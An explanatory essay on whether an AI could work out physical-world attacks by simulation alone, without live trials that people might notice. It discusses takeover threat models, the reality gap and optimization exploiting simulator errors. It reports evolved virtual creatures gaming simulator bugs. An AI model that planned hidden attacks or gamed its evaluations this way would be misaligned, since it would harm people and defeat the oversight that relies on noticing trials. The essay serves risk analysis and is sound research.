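# Can AI find physical-world exploits through simulation alone?

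## What finding an exploit by simulation alone would require

An exploit is a way of making a system do something harmful that its designers did not intend. One way to find an exploit is to try things on the system, or on a copy of it, until something goes wrong. In some accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), a capable enough AI could skip this stage by working out an attack on the physical world inside a computer model, and the attack would succeed at the first attempt. Whether an AI could do this depends partly on how well it reasons and partly on how closely a computer model can match a real machine. Engineers who test robots, cars and spacecraft have published a good deal about that match, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

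The answer matters because live trials run at the speed of the physical world, and other people may notice them. In a live trial, someone acts on the real target, or on a physical copy of it, to see what happens. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, told defenders of industrial plants that an attacker needs time to test on similar equipment, and that governments may be able to spot unusual purchases of that equipment. The essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* rejects a view that many people find comforting, that an AI would have to experiment at length before it could use a new technology against anyone, giving people "many opportunities to notice what it's doing and stop it". If the essay is right, there may be no early warning.

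A live trial can expose an attacker only if someone is watching, and a test in a private workshop may go unseen. Even an attacker who needs no trials may leave traces while gathering data or setting up the attack.

### The terms, with a delivery robot as the example

Suppose a small robot steers by camera as it carries parcels through an office building, and a certain pattern of floor tiles sends it off course. Laying that pattern on purpose is an exploit, even though the only harm is a late parcel.

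A simulator is a computer model that predicts how a system responds to actions. Its builders may work from physical laws, data or both. Here they use both, combining the mechanics of wheels with a few hours of the robot's video. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that every simulator rests on abstractions and approximations, so it always differs somewhat from the real world. They call this difference the reality gap and warn against treating it as one thing. For example, the virtual robot may have the wrong tyre friction, too sharp a camera image and too short a delay between seeing and steering, all at once.

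Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a given plan works in the simulator and how well it works in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. For example, if the tile pattern works by confusing the camera, it may still work on the real floor even if the simulator is badly wrong about tyre friction. A result found in simulation transfers if it also holds in reality. The researchers stress that transfer does not require a perfect copy of the world, which nobody can build. A plan can still work if it is robust to the differences between the simulator and reality.

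Fidelity is how accurately a simulator reproduces the properties that matter for a stated purpose, so a model of the robot can have high fidelity for delivery times and very low fidelity for odd floor patterns. Validation means checking a simulator's predictions against measurements of the real system. In its standard for models and simulations, NASA (2024) also ties validation to the intended use, and distinguishes it from calibration, which means adjusting the model to agree better with measurements. Someone who tunes the virtual robot to last month's drives and then checks it against the same drives learns little about how well it will predict next month's. The standard also defines a domain of validation, the range of inputs over which the model's outputs agree well with measurements. If nobody ever drove the robot over strange tiles, those tiles lie outside that range. NASA (2026) traces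 its guidance on simulation to the investigation of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the two ways a simulator can mislead false alarms and false confidence. A false alarm is a failure that occurs in the simulator but not in reality. False confidence arises when conditions in the simulator are easier than in reality, so a failure of the real system does not appear. Precision and recall measure how common these errors are. Precision is the share of predicted failures that occur in reality, and recall is the share of real failures that the simulator predicted. Suppose the simulator flags ten tile patterns, four of which work on the real robot, and twenty patterns in total would work. Precision is then 40 per cent and recall 20 per cent. Recall matters more to the building's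 owner, because sixteen working patterns remain unknown. Precision matters much more to somebody who needs only one pattern but wants it to work at the first attempt.

Low recall has two causes. The search may miss a weakness inside the model, which follows from what the simulator represents, or the weakness may lie outside the model because it depends on something the simulator leaves out. If the simulator contains the tiles, the camera and the steering software, and the software mistakes a row of dark tiles for a wall, enough search will find the mistake. But suppose the real robot loses its way only where floor polish throws glare into the lens, and the virtual floor has no gloss. No amount of searching in that simulator will reveal the problem. The builders would first have to add gloss, and they would need some reason to think of it.

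### How much contact with reality "alone" allows

"Simulation alone" is an imprecise condition because a searcher can know about a target in several ways, some of which involve more contact with the target itself than others.

| Degree of contact | What the searcher works from | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| General physical knowledge | Laws of mechanics, optics and electronics | How wheels grip and lenses form images |
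| Public data | Manuals, research papers, published datasets | The maker's brochure and papers on camera steering |
| Recorded data from the target | Measurements that other people took of this system | Logs and video from this robot's past drives |
| A physical replica | Trials on a copy | A robot of the same type on a test floor |
| The target itself | Trials on the real system where it works | This robot in its own corridor |

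An AI working by simulation alone can use general knowledge, public data and recordings, but it can't work on the target or a replica, since either counts as a live trial. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers feed simulated inputs to a real component, such as the robot's control board. This isn't simulation alone either, because the component is physical. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that plan with learned models of their surroundings, recommends treating simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests and physical trials as separate kinds of evidence.

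A simulator fitted to the robot's logs relies on other people's physical trials, because the logs record what happened when someone drove the robot and it bumped into things. A simulator built from public data also relies on trials, though less directly, since a published friction value comes from an experiment. An AI that finds an exploit in either simulator has avoided only further experiments, which is a weaker achievement than finding one without any experimental data.

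Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that a fixed recording cannot capture how a system's actions change what it observes next. The robot's video shows the corridor only from the path the robot took. If the robot had swerved left, its camera would have recorded a different view, which the simulator has to generate from a model.

A commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* gave an example of how much data from the target itself can matter. The commenter argued that no intelligence could expertly play an unfamiliar pinball table from a photograph, because the photograph would not capture irregularities such as worn bumpers and an uneven surface. The commenter granted that learning the table would not take thousands of practice games, and that a modest number would be enough, as would a careful scan with suitable sensors. A scan is not a trial in the ordinary sense, but it still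 requires someone to go to the table.

NASA's standard scores a model's validation from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, with higher levels requiring closer contact with the real system. Level 1 requires a sound and well-understood concept. At level 2, the model's results must agree with measurements from a representative system. Level 3 requires measurements of the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires them in its actual operating environment, over the whole range in which it operates. A more accurate simulator can replace the measurements only if it meets the same level itself, so validation must ultimately rest on physical measurement.

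On this scale, a searcher with only general knowledge could reach level 1 for the delivery robot. Published measurements of a similar robot might raise the model to level 2. Higher levels require data from this robot, and those data validate the model only under the conditions in which they were recorded. The scale grades how well people have checked a model, so an unchecked simulator may still be accurate. But the searcher could not know this, which is a serious handicap for an attack that must work the first time.

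Even a replica leaves some doubt. Researchers on automated driving often use small-scale cars with real sensors and motors, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that success on these does not by itself show that results will transfer to full-size vehicles.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that an AI could find a working physical exploit by simulation alone combines several assumptions that can fail separately.

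1. The data already available suffice to build a good enough simulator. "Good enough" means faithful in whatever the exploit turns on, so the standard shifts with the exploit. The relevant evidence is how much real measurement has gone into useful robot simulators and into digital twins, which are models of one particular physical system that their operators keep up to date with data from it.

2. A search in the simulator finds real weaknesses and not simulator errors. The search looks for anything that makes the virtual robot fail, and a bug in the virtual floor will do as well as a flaw in the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a control policy, the rule by which a robot turns what it perceives into action, can score very well in simulation simply by abusing the model's inaccuracies. Documented cases of such abuse bear most directly on this premise.

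3. The simulator includes the effects on which the exploit depends. Aljalbout and colleagues count wear, heat and sagging battery voltage among the things that simulators often omit or simplify. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks from AI systems that act through physical bodies, adds human behaviour and long interactions in cluttered places. Here the evidence comes from studies of omitted effects and of conditions in which nobody had tested the model.

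4. What the search finds works at the first real attempt. The best evidence is a count: how often a simulated failure recurs when engineers run the same case on the machine, or how often a simulated chip or material works when somebody makes it. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of automated driving, report that failures found in simulation may transfer only partially to the corresponding physical platform.

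5. The searcher needs no real feedback on the way. People who build simulators ordinarily compare the model with reality, correct it and compare again. Robotics projects show how far they can cut this loop short. Cyber ranges, isolated computer networks built for practising or testing attack and defence, show what happens when the target is software and a copy can be nearly exact.

Most of the open disagreement is about the last premise. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that thinking can replace many experiments. *Contra EY* says Yudkowsky's argument assumes, without stating it, that AI can succeed without much trial and error.

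Simulation can sometimes still help when a premise fails. If the simulator omits the effect on which an exploit depends, the search cannot find that exploit. But if the search returns real weaknesses mixed with simulator errors, the searcher has a short list and needs live trials only to learn which entries work. In the tile example, four of the ten flagged patterns work. One pattern chosen at random has a four in ten chance of working, but someone who can try three different ones has a five in six chance that at least one works. The weaker claim that simulation greatly reduces the number of live trials can therefore be true even where the stronger claim that simulation alone is enough is false. The difference matters to defenders because each live trial gives them a chance to notice something.

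### From a weakness to a catastrophe

All five premises concern finding a weakness and using it for the first time. Carrying out a plan also requires someone to lay the tiles in the right corridor before the robot comes by, and the plan has to survive a cleaner who moves a mat or a receptionist who picks the robot up and turns it round. *Towards Safe World Models* asks evaluators to record separately whether an attack changed the system's plan, whether a violation actually followed, and how the system behaved after a reset. It also observes that long physical tests expose delays, failing sensors and human intervention, which short simulated episodes can hide. Success in a ten-second simulation is therefore weak evidence that a plan will keep working for a week.

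A local failure, such as one robot entering the wrong corridor, is also far from a catastrophe. Large-scale harm would require many systems to fail together and the people in charge to be unable to stop or repair them. Simulation is at about its weakest for failures of this kind. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports that rare catastrophic failures are especially hard to model because they supply little data and often arise from perception, control and interaction affecting one another in ways that current tools capture poorly. Researchers also cannot safely stage such failures to check their models.

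A catastrophe requires some things that have little to do with simulators. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, described what his team thought an AI would need to cause human extinction, a stricter test than catastrophe. It would need to have extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, win human help and stay hidden for long enough, and be able to carry on without people to support it. The team judged that an AI lacking any of these would fail, but thought it plausible that someone could create one that had them all. A perfect simulator might help such an AI plan, but would not give it control of physical systems. An AI with a poor simulator might still attack using a weakness that somebody had already found by other means.

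## The dispute over whether reasoning can replace experiment

Both sides accept that an AI would need some information about the physical world. They disagree about how much of it the AI would have to gather by experiment and how much it could work out by reasoning about what people have already recorded. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for the power of reasoning since at least 2008. His critics mainly cite the history of invention and the limits of computation.

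### The case for reasoning

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. One was that AGI could learn from less evidence than people need. He cited AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also thought a sufficiently intelligent AI with a moderately good channel to the outside world could build up physical power of its own without much difficulty, and he sketched a speculative scenario involving molecular-scale machines.

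AlphaZero learned entirely in simulation, and what it learned transferred to real games because the rules of Go define exactly what every move does, so a simulated game is the same as a real one. Nobody has equally exact rules for how a rubber wheel behaves on a damp floor. Although AlphaZero is good evidence of what search can achieve with a perfect simulator, it is very little evidence that an AI could obtain one for a physical machine.

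Yudkowsky had made a more general argument in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. In the story, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and spell out a message of 4,194,304 bits. Further instalments follow every ten years. The people of Earth, who are smarter on average than real people, work out much of the physics of the senders' universe from the first few. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity as one hypothesis by the third frame.

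The argument rests on information theory. One yes-or-no observation can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty well-chosen observations could pick out one possibility from about a million equally likely ones, and forty could do so from about a trillion. A short video contains far more than forty bits. Yudkowsky concludes that there is a limit to what an AI could learn from existing data, but that it is far above anything people achieve.

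The second limit he states, which matters more for exploits, is that a bit of data gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Suppose the left wheel of the delivery robot has worn down. An AI might learn a great deal about how wheels wear from video of similar robots in other buildings, but however intelligent it is, it can't learn from that video how worn this wheel is.

Even in the story, the theorists keep having to correct their ideas as new data arrive. The second instalment counts against one of the two leading theories, and the third forces a major revision of the other. The scientists can, however, test theories without waiting for more data. They show students only the first 32 rows of a 256-row message the students have never seen, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. An AI could test a simulator against old recordings in the same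 way.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They concede that faster thinking would not speed up everything. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

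They then list ways to shorten the remaining hour. An AI could look for a faster test, run many crude tests in parallel, or ask several questions in one experiment and separate the answers from the messy results. These methods all still use experiments, and only two others on the list remove a test altogether. The AI might find the answer in earlier observations, or it might build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

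Yudkowsky and Soares give general relativity as an example of the first. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so they argue that careful thinkers could have accepted it without waiting for astronomers to test it by photographing the 1919 solar eclipse. For the second, they cite GPS satellites, whose builders programmed in two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.

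The Mercury example shows that old data can settle a new question. But general relativity holds everywhere, so a planet's orbit is as good a place to test it as any. The grip of one corridor floor is a local fact that cannot be worked out from Mercury's orbit. An exploit may depend on general laws, local facts or both, and the Mercury example supports reasoning only about the laws. Preparing for ten guesses is also useful, but it would not help against something nobody had thought of, such as the glare from floor polish.

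In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of the online material, Yudkowsky and Soares call the design of very advanced technology "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and expect the testing phase to be fairly short. They also say that a first idea for a very novel, complex design "is almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere", and that the argument of their book does not depend on this technology. They are two of the best-known advocates of reasoning, yet their claim is weaker than the claim that simulation alone would be enough. A short testing phase could be almost as worrying, though, if it were brief enough to escape notice.

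*AGI Ruin* also contains an argument that seems to point the other way. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from people having to make a powerful AI safe on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He says people can solve very hard problems when they get many tries. If first tries are so hard for people, they might also be hard for an AI planning an attack. The natural reply, that the AI would be far more intelligent, assumes that intelligence greatly reduces the number of tries a problem needs, which is the point in dispute.

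One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how hard it is to settle whether reasoning can replace experiment. For decades, most builders of neural networks used a complicated mathematical function where a very simple one works much better. A more able mind might have seen this at once, or it might have had to test both functions, as people did.

### The record of invention

Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY*, published a week after *AGI Ruin*, compared inventions that were developed quickly with inventions that had little earlier work behind them. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but aircraft engineers by then had decades of experience. The Wright brothers, who had none of that experience to draw on, took four years to build a successful prototype, and another 23 years passed before anyone mass-produced aeroplanes. Submarines took 63 years to go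 from a working concept to sinking a warship. Sokolsky predicted that an AGI, however intelligent, would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of human labour, because until then people would have to carry out its experiments.

These figures are a poor guide to how long an exploit would take to find. Many of them include the time needed to make an invention cheap and common, which an attacker may not need to do. A commenter on the post added that submarine development had lacked urgency for long periods, and that other inventions had to wait for better materials or more researchers. The Wrights' four years are more relevant than the full 27, and a mind that works much faster might take less than four.

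Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, one of the quick cases, supports Sokolsky's argument more than he noticed. Moderna produced the first batch 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but then spent most of 2020 testing the vaccine's safety and effectiveness in clinical trials. Better design tools shortened the design work much more than the testing.

Another commenter agreed that an AGI would need a lot of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but doubted that it would be as slow as people, and expected it to be considerably faster with human cooperation. The commenter added that secrecy "might be a big constraint". An AI that hides its purpose can't openly hire a thousand technicians or publish a puzzling result and ask for help.

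Sokolsky also stressed how many people and machines it takes to make even a pencil. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* that an AI could use human infrastructure for as long as it needed to. But Sokolsky notes in a comment on his post that highly automated factories still need people to supply materials, adjust machines and finish products, and that a new chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to go through an existing production line. These constraints are a strong objection to a plan that depends on inventing and manufacturing something new, but a much weaker one to an exploit, which by definition uses a system that somebody else has already built.

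Four years later, the research group Epoch AI complained in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that this part of the debate had hardly advanced. People had thought a lot about how capable AIs might become, it argued, but rarely about how hard particular technologies are to develop. The group wants researchers to choose one technology, specify the number of AIs, their speed and their physical tools, and then estimate how long development would take. It knew of only one public analysis of this kind, on solar power.

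Epoch AI defends such estimates by citing earlier predictions that succeeded. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to show that liquid fuels could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. The group admits that it picked successes and that a list of failures might be less flattering. Tsiolkovsky's calculation is still a fair example of what reasoning can do without experiment. He correctly identified which approach could work, though engineers still had to discover how to build a working rocket.

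AI research offers another comparison, because its experiments run entirely on computers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which would increase the available thinking 900-fold. The interviewers concluded that limited computing power for experiments would probably still hold progress back, although the AIs could learn significantly more from each experiment.

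*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* is more optimistic about the pace of progress. It addresses the objection that machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to know what works. It answers that better use of experiments could keep progress fast for a long time, and that there is a good chance that shortages of computing power would not slow it until a late stage. Neither side supposes that the AIs could stop running experiments. Machine learning experiments have no reality gap, because the program under test is the real thing, yet researchers in the field still expect to need them. It would be surprising if reasoning alone worked better for physical systems, which involve things like motors and wet floors.

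### Whether a simulation must be perfect and fast

Sokolsky argued that an AGI could simulate the physical world instead of experimenting on it only if it could simulate physical systems perfectly and efficiently.

A plan with wide enough margins can work in the real world even if the simulator is imperfect. If a plan for the delivery robot works whenever the robot stops within half a metre of a wall, and the simulator predicts 20 centimetres, an error of 10 centimetres makes no difference. One commenter on *Contra EY* thought that an AI could find approximations suited to its particular problem and choose designs that avoid components whose behaviour is hard to predict. Such a design might be larger and clumsier than the best possible one, but the AI could be more confident that it would work. In a study of the limits of AI capability, Kaj Sotala of the Foundational Research Institute found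 real limits to prediction but still thought that AI could improve substantially on people.

Many simulators approximate a physical system by dividing space into small cells and time into short steps. Halving the time step and the width of the cells in all three dimensions multiplies the computation by 16, and making everything ten times finer multiplies it by 10,000. Whoever runs the simulator therefore has to decide which details to represent only coarsely, and an undiscovered weakness may depend on one of them.

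Sokolsky's second requirement is efficiency. Sokolsky argued that efficient simulation would require either that P equals NP or that the problems relevant to the AGI's goals are not NP-hard. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, but no one has proved it.

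Until October 2026, a critic could also have cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P not being equal to NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a logical formula satisfies all its clauses, when each clause has three variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so each added variable doubles the work of trying them all. The hypothesis was that any method must take exponentially long in the worst case.

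Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis. An internal Claude model discovered a method for solving 3-SAT with n variables whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, with a proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. A method that took 2 to the power of √n steps would fit that description. For 10,000 variables, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, which is still far too many for any existing computer.

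The refutation removes a theoretical support for the hardness argument but does not give an AI a usable tool. OpenAI published a separate refutation in the same week. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger formula. His calculation does not cover Anthropic's algorithm. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, noted that refuting the hypothesis does not prove that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

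The hardness argument was weak even before the refutation. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes the hypothesis as a claim about worst-case time, so it implies that some formulas are very hard but leaves open whether a particular engineer's formula is. Chip designers routinely use 3-SAT-type programs on formulas with huge numbers of variables, and often get answers quickly because real designs have a lot of structure. An attacker also needs only a plan that works, which can be much easier to find than the best one. Finally, NP-hardness mostly concerns searching among many plans. Predicting what a given plan will do is a different task, which may be easy or hard for other reasons.

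Some of those other reasons are serious. In a chaotic system, small errors grow rapidly. If an error in the starting measurements doubles every second, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about ten seconds, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Neither a faster computer nor a proof that P equals NP would help, since the problem lies in the measurements. They also could not reveal the condition of a worn wheel that nobody had inspected.

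### Plans with many steps

Another objection is that even if approximate simulation is possible, its errors compound over a whole plan. Each step has to work within the first few tries, with almost no experiments. Suppose a plan has five necessary steps that succeed or fail independently. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵). If each has a 60 per cent chance, the plan has only an 8 per cent chance. For the plan to have a 90 per cent chance, each step would need to be almost 98 per cent reliable.

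This arithmetic shows how quickly moderate uncertainty about single steps becomes severe uncertainty about a long plan, so a scenario can sound convincing at every stage and still be unlikely as a whole. It can't show that catastrophic plans would fail, because nobody knows the right numbers for any of them.

An AI could improve its chances by retrying failed steps. The table gives the chance that all five steps eventually work, assuming each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

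| Chance that one attempt at a step works | No retries | Up to one retry per step | Up to two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 59 per cent | 95 per cent | over 99 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 8 per cent | 42 per cent | 72 per cent |

Even one retry makes a large difference, but every retry follows a live trial, and some failures rule out another attempt. Yudkowsky himself makes this point in *AGI Ruin*, where he says that nobody using an AI for one drastic act to protect the world would get a thousand failed tries, "because people will notice".

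Assuming that the steps are independent can make a plan look either less or more likely to succeed than it is. Suppose all five steps depend on the same estimate of floor friction, which has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and every step works if the estimate is right and fails if it is wrong. The plan then has a 60 per cent chance of success instead of 8 per cent. But retrying a failed step doesn't help unless the estimate is corrected. Backup plans have the same weakness if the AI designed them all in one faulty simulator.

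Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a thousand approaches to an engineering problem can fail and one success is still enough. That is true for an inventor who can keep trying after each failure, but an attacker who must succeed the first time would need the simulator to rule out the thousand that fail in advance.

### Choosing an easier task

Advocates can also reply that an attacker only has to break something, which is usually easier than building it. A machine needs all its essential parts to work, so the failure of any one can stop it. Suppose an AI identifies twenty possible flaws in a system, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being real. The chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, which would alarm someone trying to build a reliable machine but helps an attacker.

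The attacker is in a weaker position than that figure suggests. As with the floor tiles, only live trials would show which flaws are real, and a single try still has just a 10 per cent chance of success.

Causing some failure is much easier than causing a particular one. Anybody can stop a delivery robot by leaving a chair in its way, but sending it to a chosen office on another floor requires control over its whole route, which is more like building than breaking. Engineers also expect parts to fail, and they add backups, automatic cut-outs and repair crews to keep one failure from causing others. The advantage of breaking over building is therefore greatest for small, crude harm and shrinks as the intended effect becomes larger or more specific.

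Sokolsky thought that the ways an AI indifferent to its own survival might destroy humanity were either things people could already do without AI or things that would need a great deal of trial and error. A commenter replied that doing a familiar thing much faster can matter enormously, and gave the example of calculating a million digits of pi by hand. This is a good reason to worry about AI in general, but less of a reason to worry about simulation in particular, because an AI that uses a known method doesn't need to discover anything.

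Most of the remaining case for simulation alone rests on the AI's freedom to choose its plan. It could look for short plans with wide margins for error and discard any step that it can't predict well. Three steps at 90 per cent give a 73 per cent chance of success, compared with 8 per cent for five steps at 60. But to choose this way, the AI has to know which of its predictions deserve 90 per cent confidence, and when a simulator is wrong, its output usually doesn't show it.

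## How a search can exploit the simulator's own errors

A search can go badly wrong even if its simulator is accurate almost everywhere. If someone thinks of one plan for the delivery robot and then simulates it, the simulator's errors may raise or lower the plan's score. But a search that simulates thousands of plans keeps the one with the highest score, which may be high because the plan is good or because the simulator is wrong in its favour. The more plans the search compares, the more chances there are for an error to inflate a score.

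### Creatures that evolved to use bugs

Some of the clearest examples come from digital evolution, in which a program makes varied copies of virtual creatures, keeps those that score best and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of results that surprised the researchers who ran such programs.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, using a simple method that worked well for ordinary movement but built up errors during fast movement. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When Sims selected for jumping instead, some creatures evolved to knock two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into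 the air.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem when they evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which could sink into the ground during one long step before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots extra energy that let them vibrate across the ground.

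In 1997, Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design software that would bring a landing aircraft to a smooth stop. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. The solutions applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle stop.

Lehman and colleagues chose striking stories from 90 submissions, so we can't tell from their collection how often searches find bugs. The bugs were also fairly easy to spot, because the results were absurd. Anyone who knows that a swimmer can't get energy from nothing would reject Sims's twitching creatures, and an AI could automatically discard any simulated run that breaks a known law of physics. But this check wouldn't catch a virtual floor that is 10 per cent too slippery, because a floor that slippery is physically possible.

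Fixing one bug may also expose another. William Punch worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this. The next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. But after Sims fixed the faults, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that were consistent with physics.

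One story in the collection involves a real weakness. In a university course in 1997, students' programs played a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed. The player exploited a fault in the opposing programs themselves, not a model of them, so there was no reality gap.

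### The two gaps as formulas

Aljalbout and colleagues give formulas that help to explain why a simulator can pass ordinary tests and still mislead a search. They divide the reality gap mainly into a dynamics gap, which concerns how things move and change, and a perception gap, which concerns what the sensors report:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

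$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here *s* is a state, such as the delivery robot's position and speed, and *a* is an action, such as a command to the wheels. *T* gives the probability of each possible next state after that action, and the dot stands for all those next states. *O* does the same for sensor readings. *D* is any measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. 𝔼 is an average over the states and actions that occur in the real system, written $\mathcal{M}_r$, in the first formula, and over the real states, $\mathcal{S}_r$, in the second.

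For a given policy, the performance gap is

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \big|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\big|, \qquad J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The policy is π, and $\mathcal{M}_s$ is the simulated system. *J* is the total reward the policy earns on average, where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and, in this formula, *T* is the last step. In a search for exploits, the reward measures how well the exploit works. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

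The reality gap is an average over what really happens, so it gives little weight to rare situations. If a simulator models a robot correctly in 99.9 per cent of the situations that real robots meet, its dynamics gap may be tiny. But a search for strange behaviour can stay entirely within the remaining 0.1 per cent, where the simulator may be badly wrong and its builders have the least data for correcting it. The plan that the search returns can therefore have a large performance gap even though the reality gap is small.

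### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even if the simulator has no systematic bias, the option that a search ranks first will tend to perform worse in reality than in simulation. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This holds even when each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high.

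Suppose a search compares 1,000 tile patterns, and each pattern's score in simulation is its true merit plus the simulator's error. Merit and error are independent, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the average largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution as (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴. For 1,000 draws this is 3.24, so the winning pattern scores on average about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Merit and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winner's score is error, and its true merit is about 2.3.

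The table shows how this changes with the size of the simulator's errors and the number of patterns.

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner of 1,000: score | Winner of 1,000: true merit | Winner of 1,000,000: score | Winner of 1,000,000: true merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

A larger search finds better patterns, but it also widens the gap between the winner's score and its true merit. With an error of 2, making the search a thousand times as large raises the winner's true merit by less than one point and its score by almost four.

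*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, says that the problem is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad choice. In the example, the pattern with the highest score is still the best one to pick, since a random pattern is worth 0 on average. The forecast matters most to an attacker who gets only one attempt. Suppose a pattern works only if its true merit is above 3. A pattern that scores 4.6 has only about a 16 per cent chance of working, even though its score is well above 3.

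The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. For three equally good options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and to 0.07 when they are three units apart, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their own paper. They had published 0.22 and 0.00, so the disappointment falls more slowly than they first reported.

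Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example with 1,000 patterns, it halves every score. The corrected estimates are right on average, and when some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction can also change which option ranks first. But the searcher has to know how large the simulator's errors are, which requires measuring the real system.

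### When a few errors are enormous

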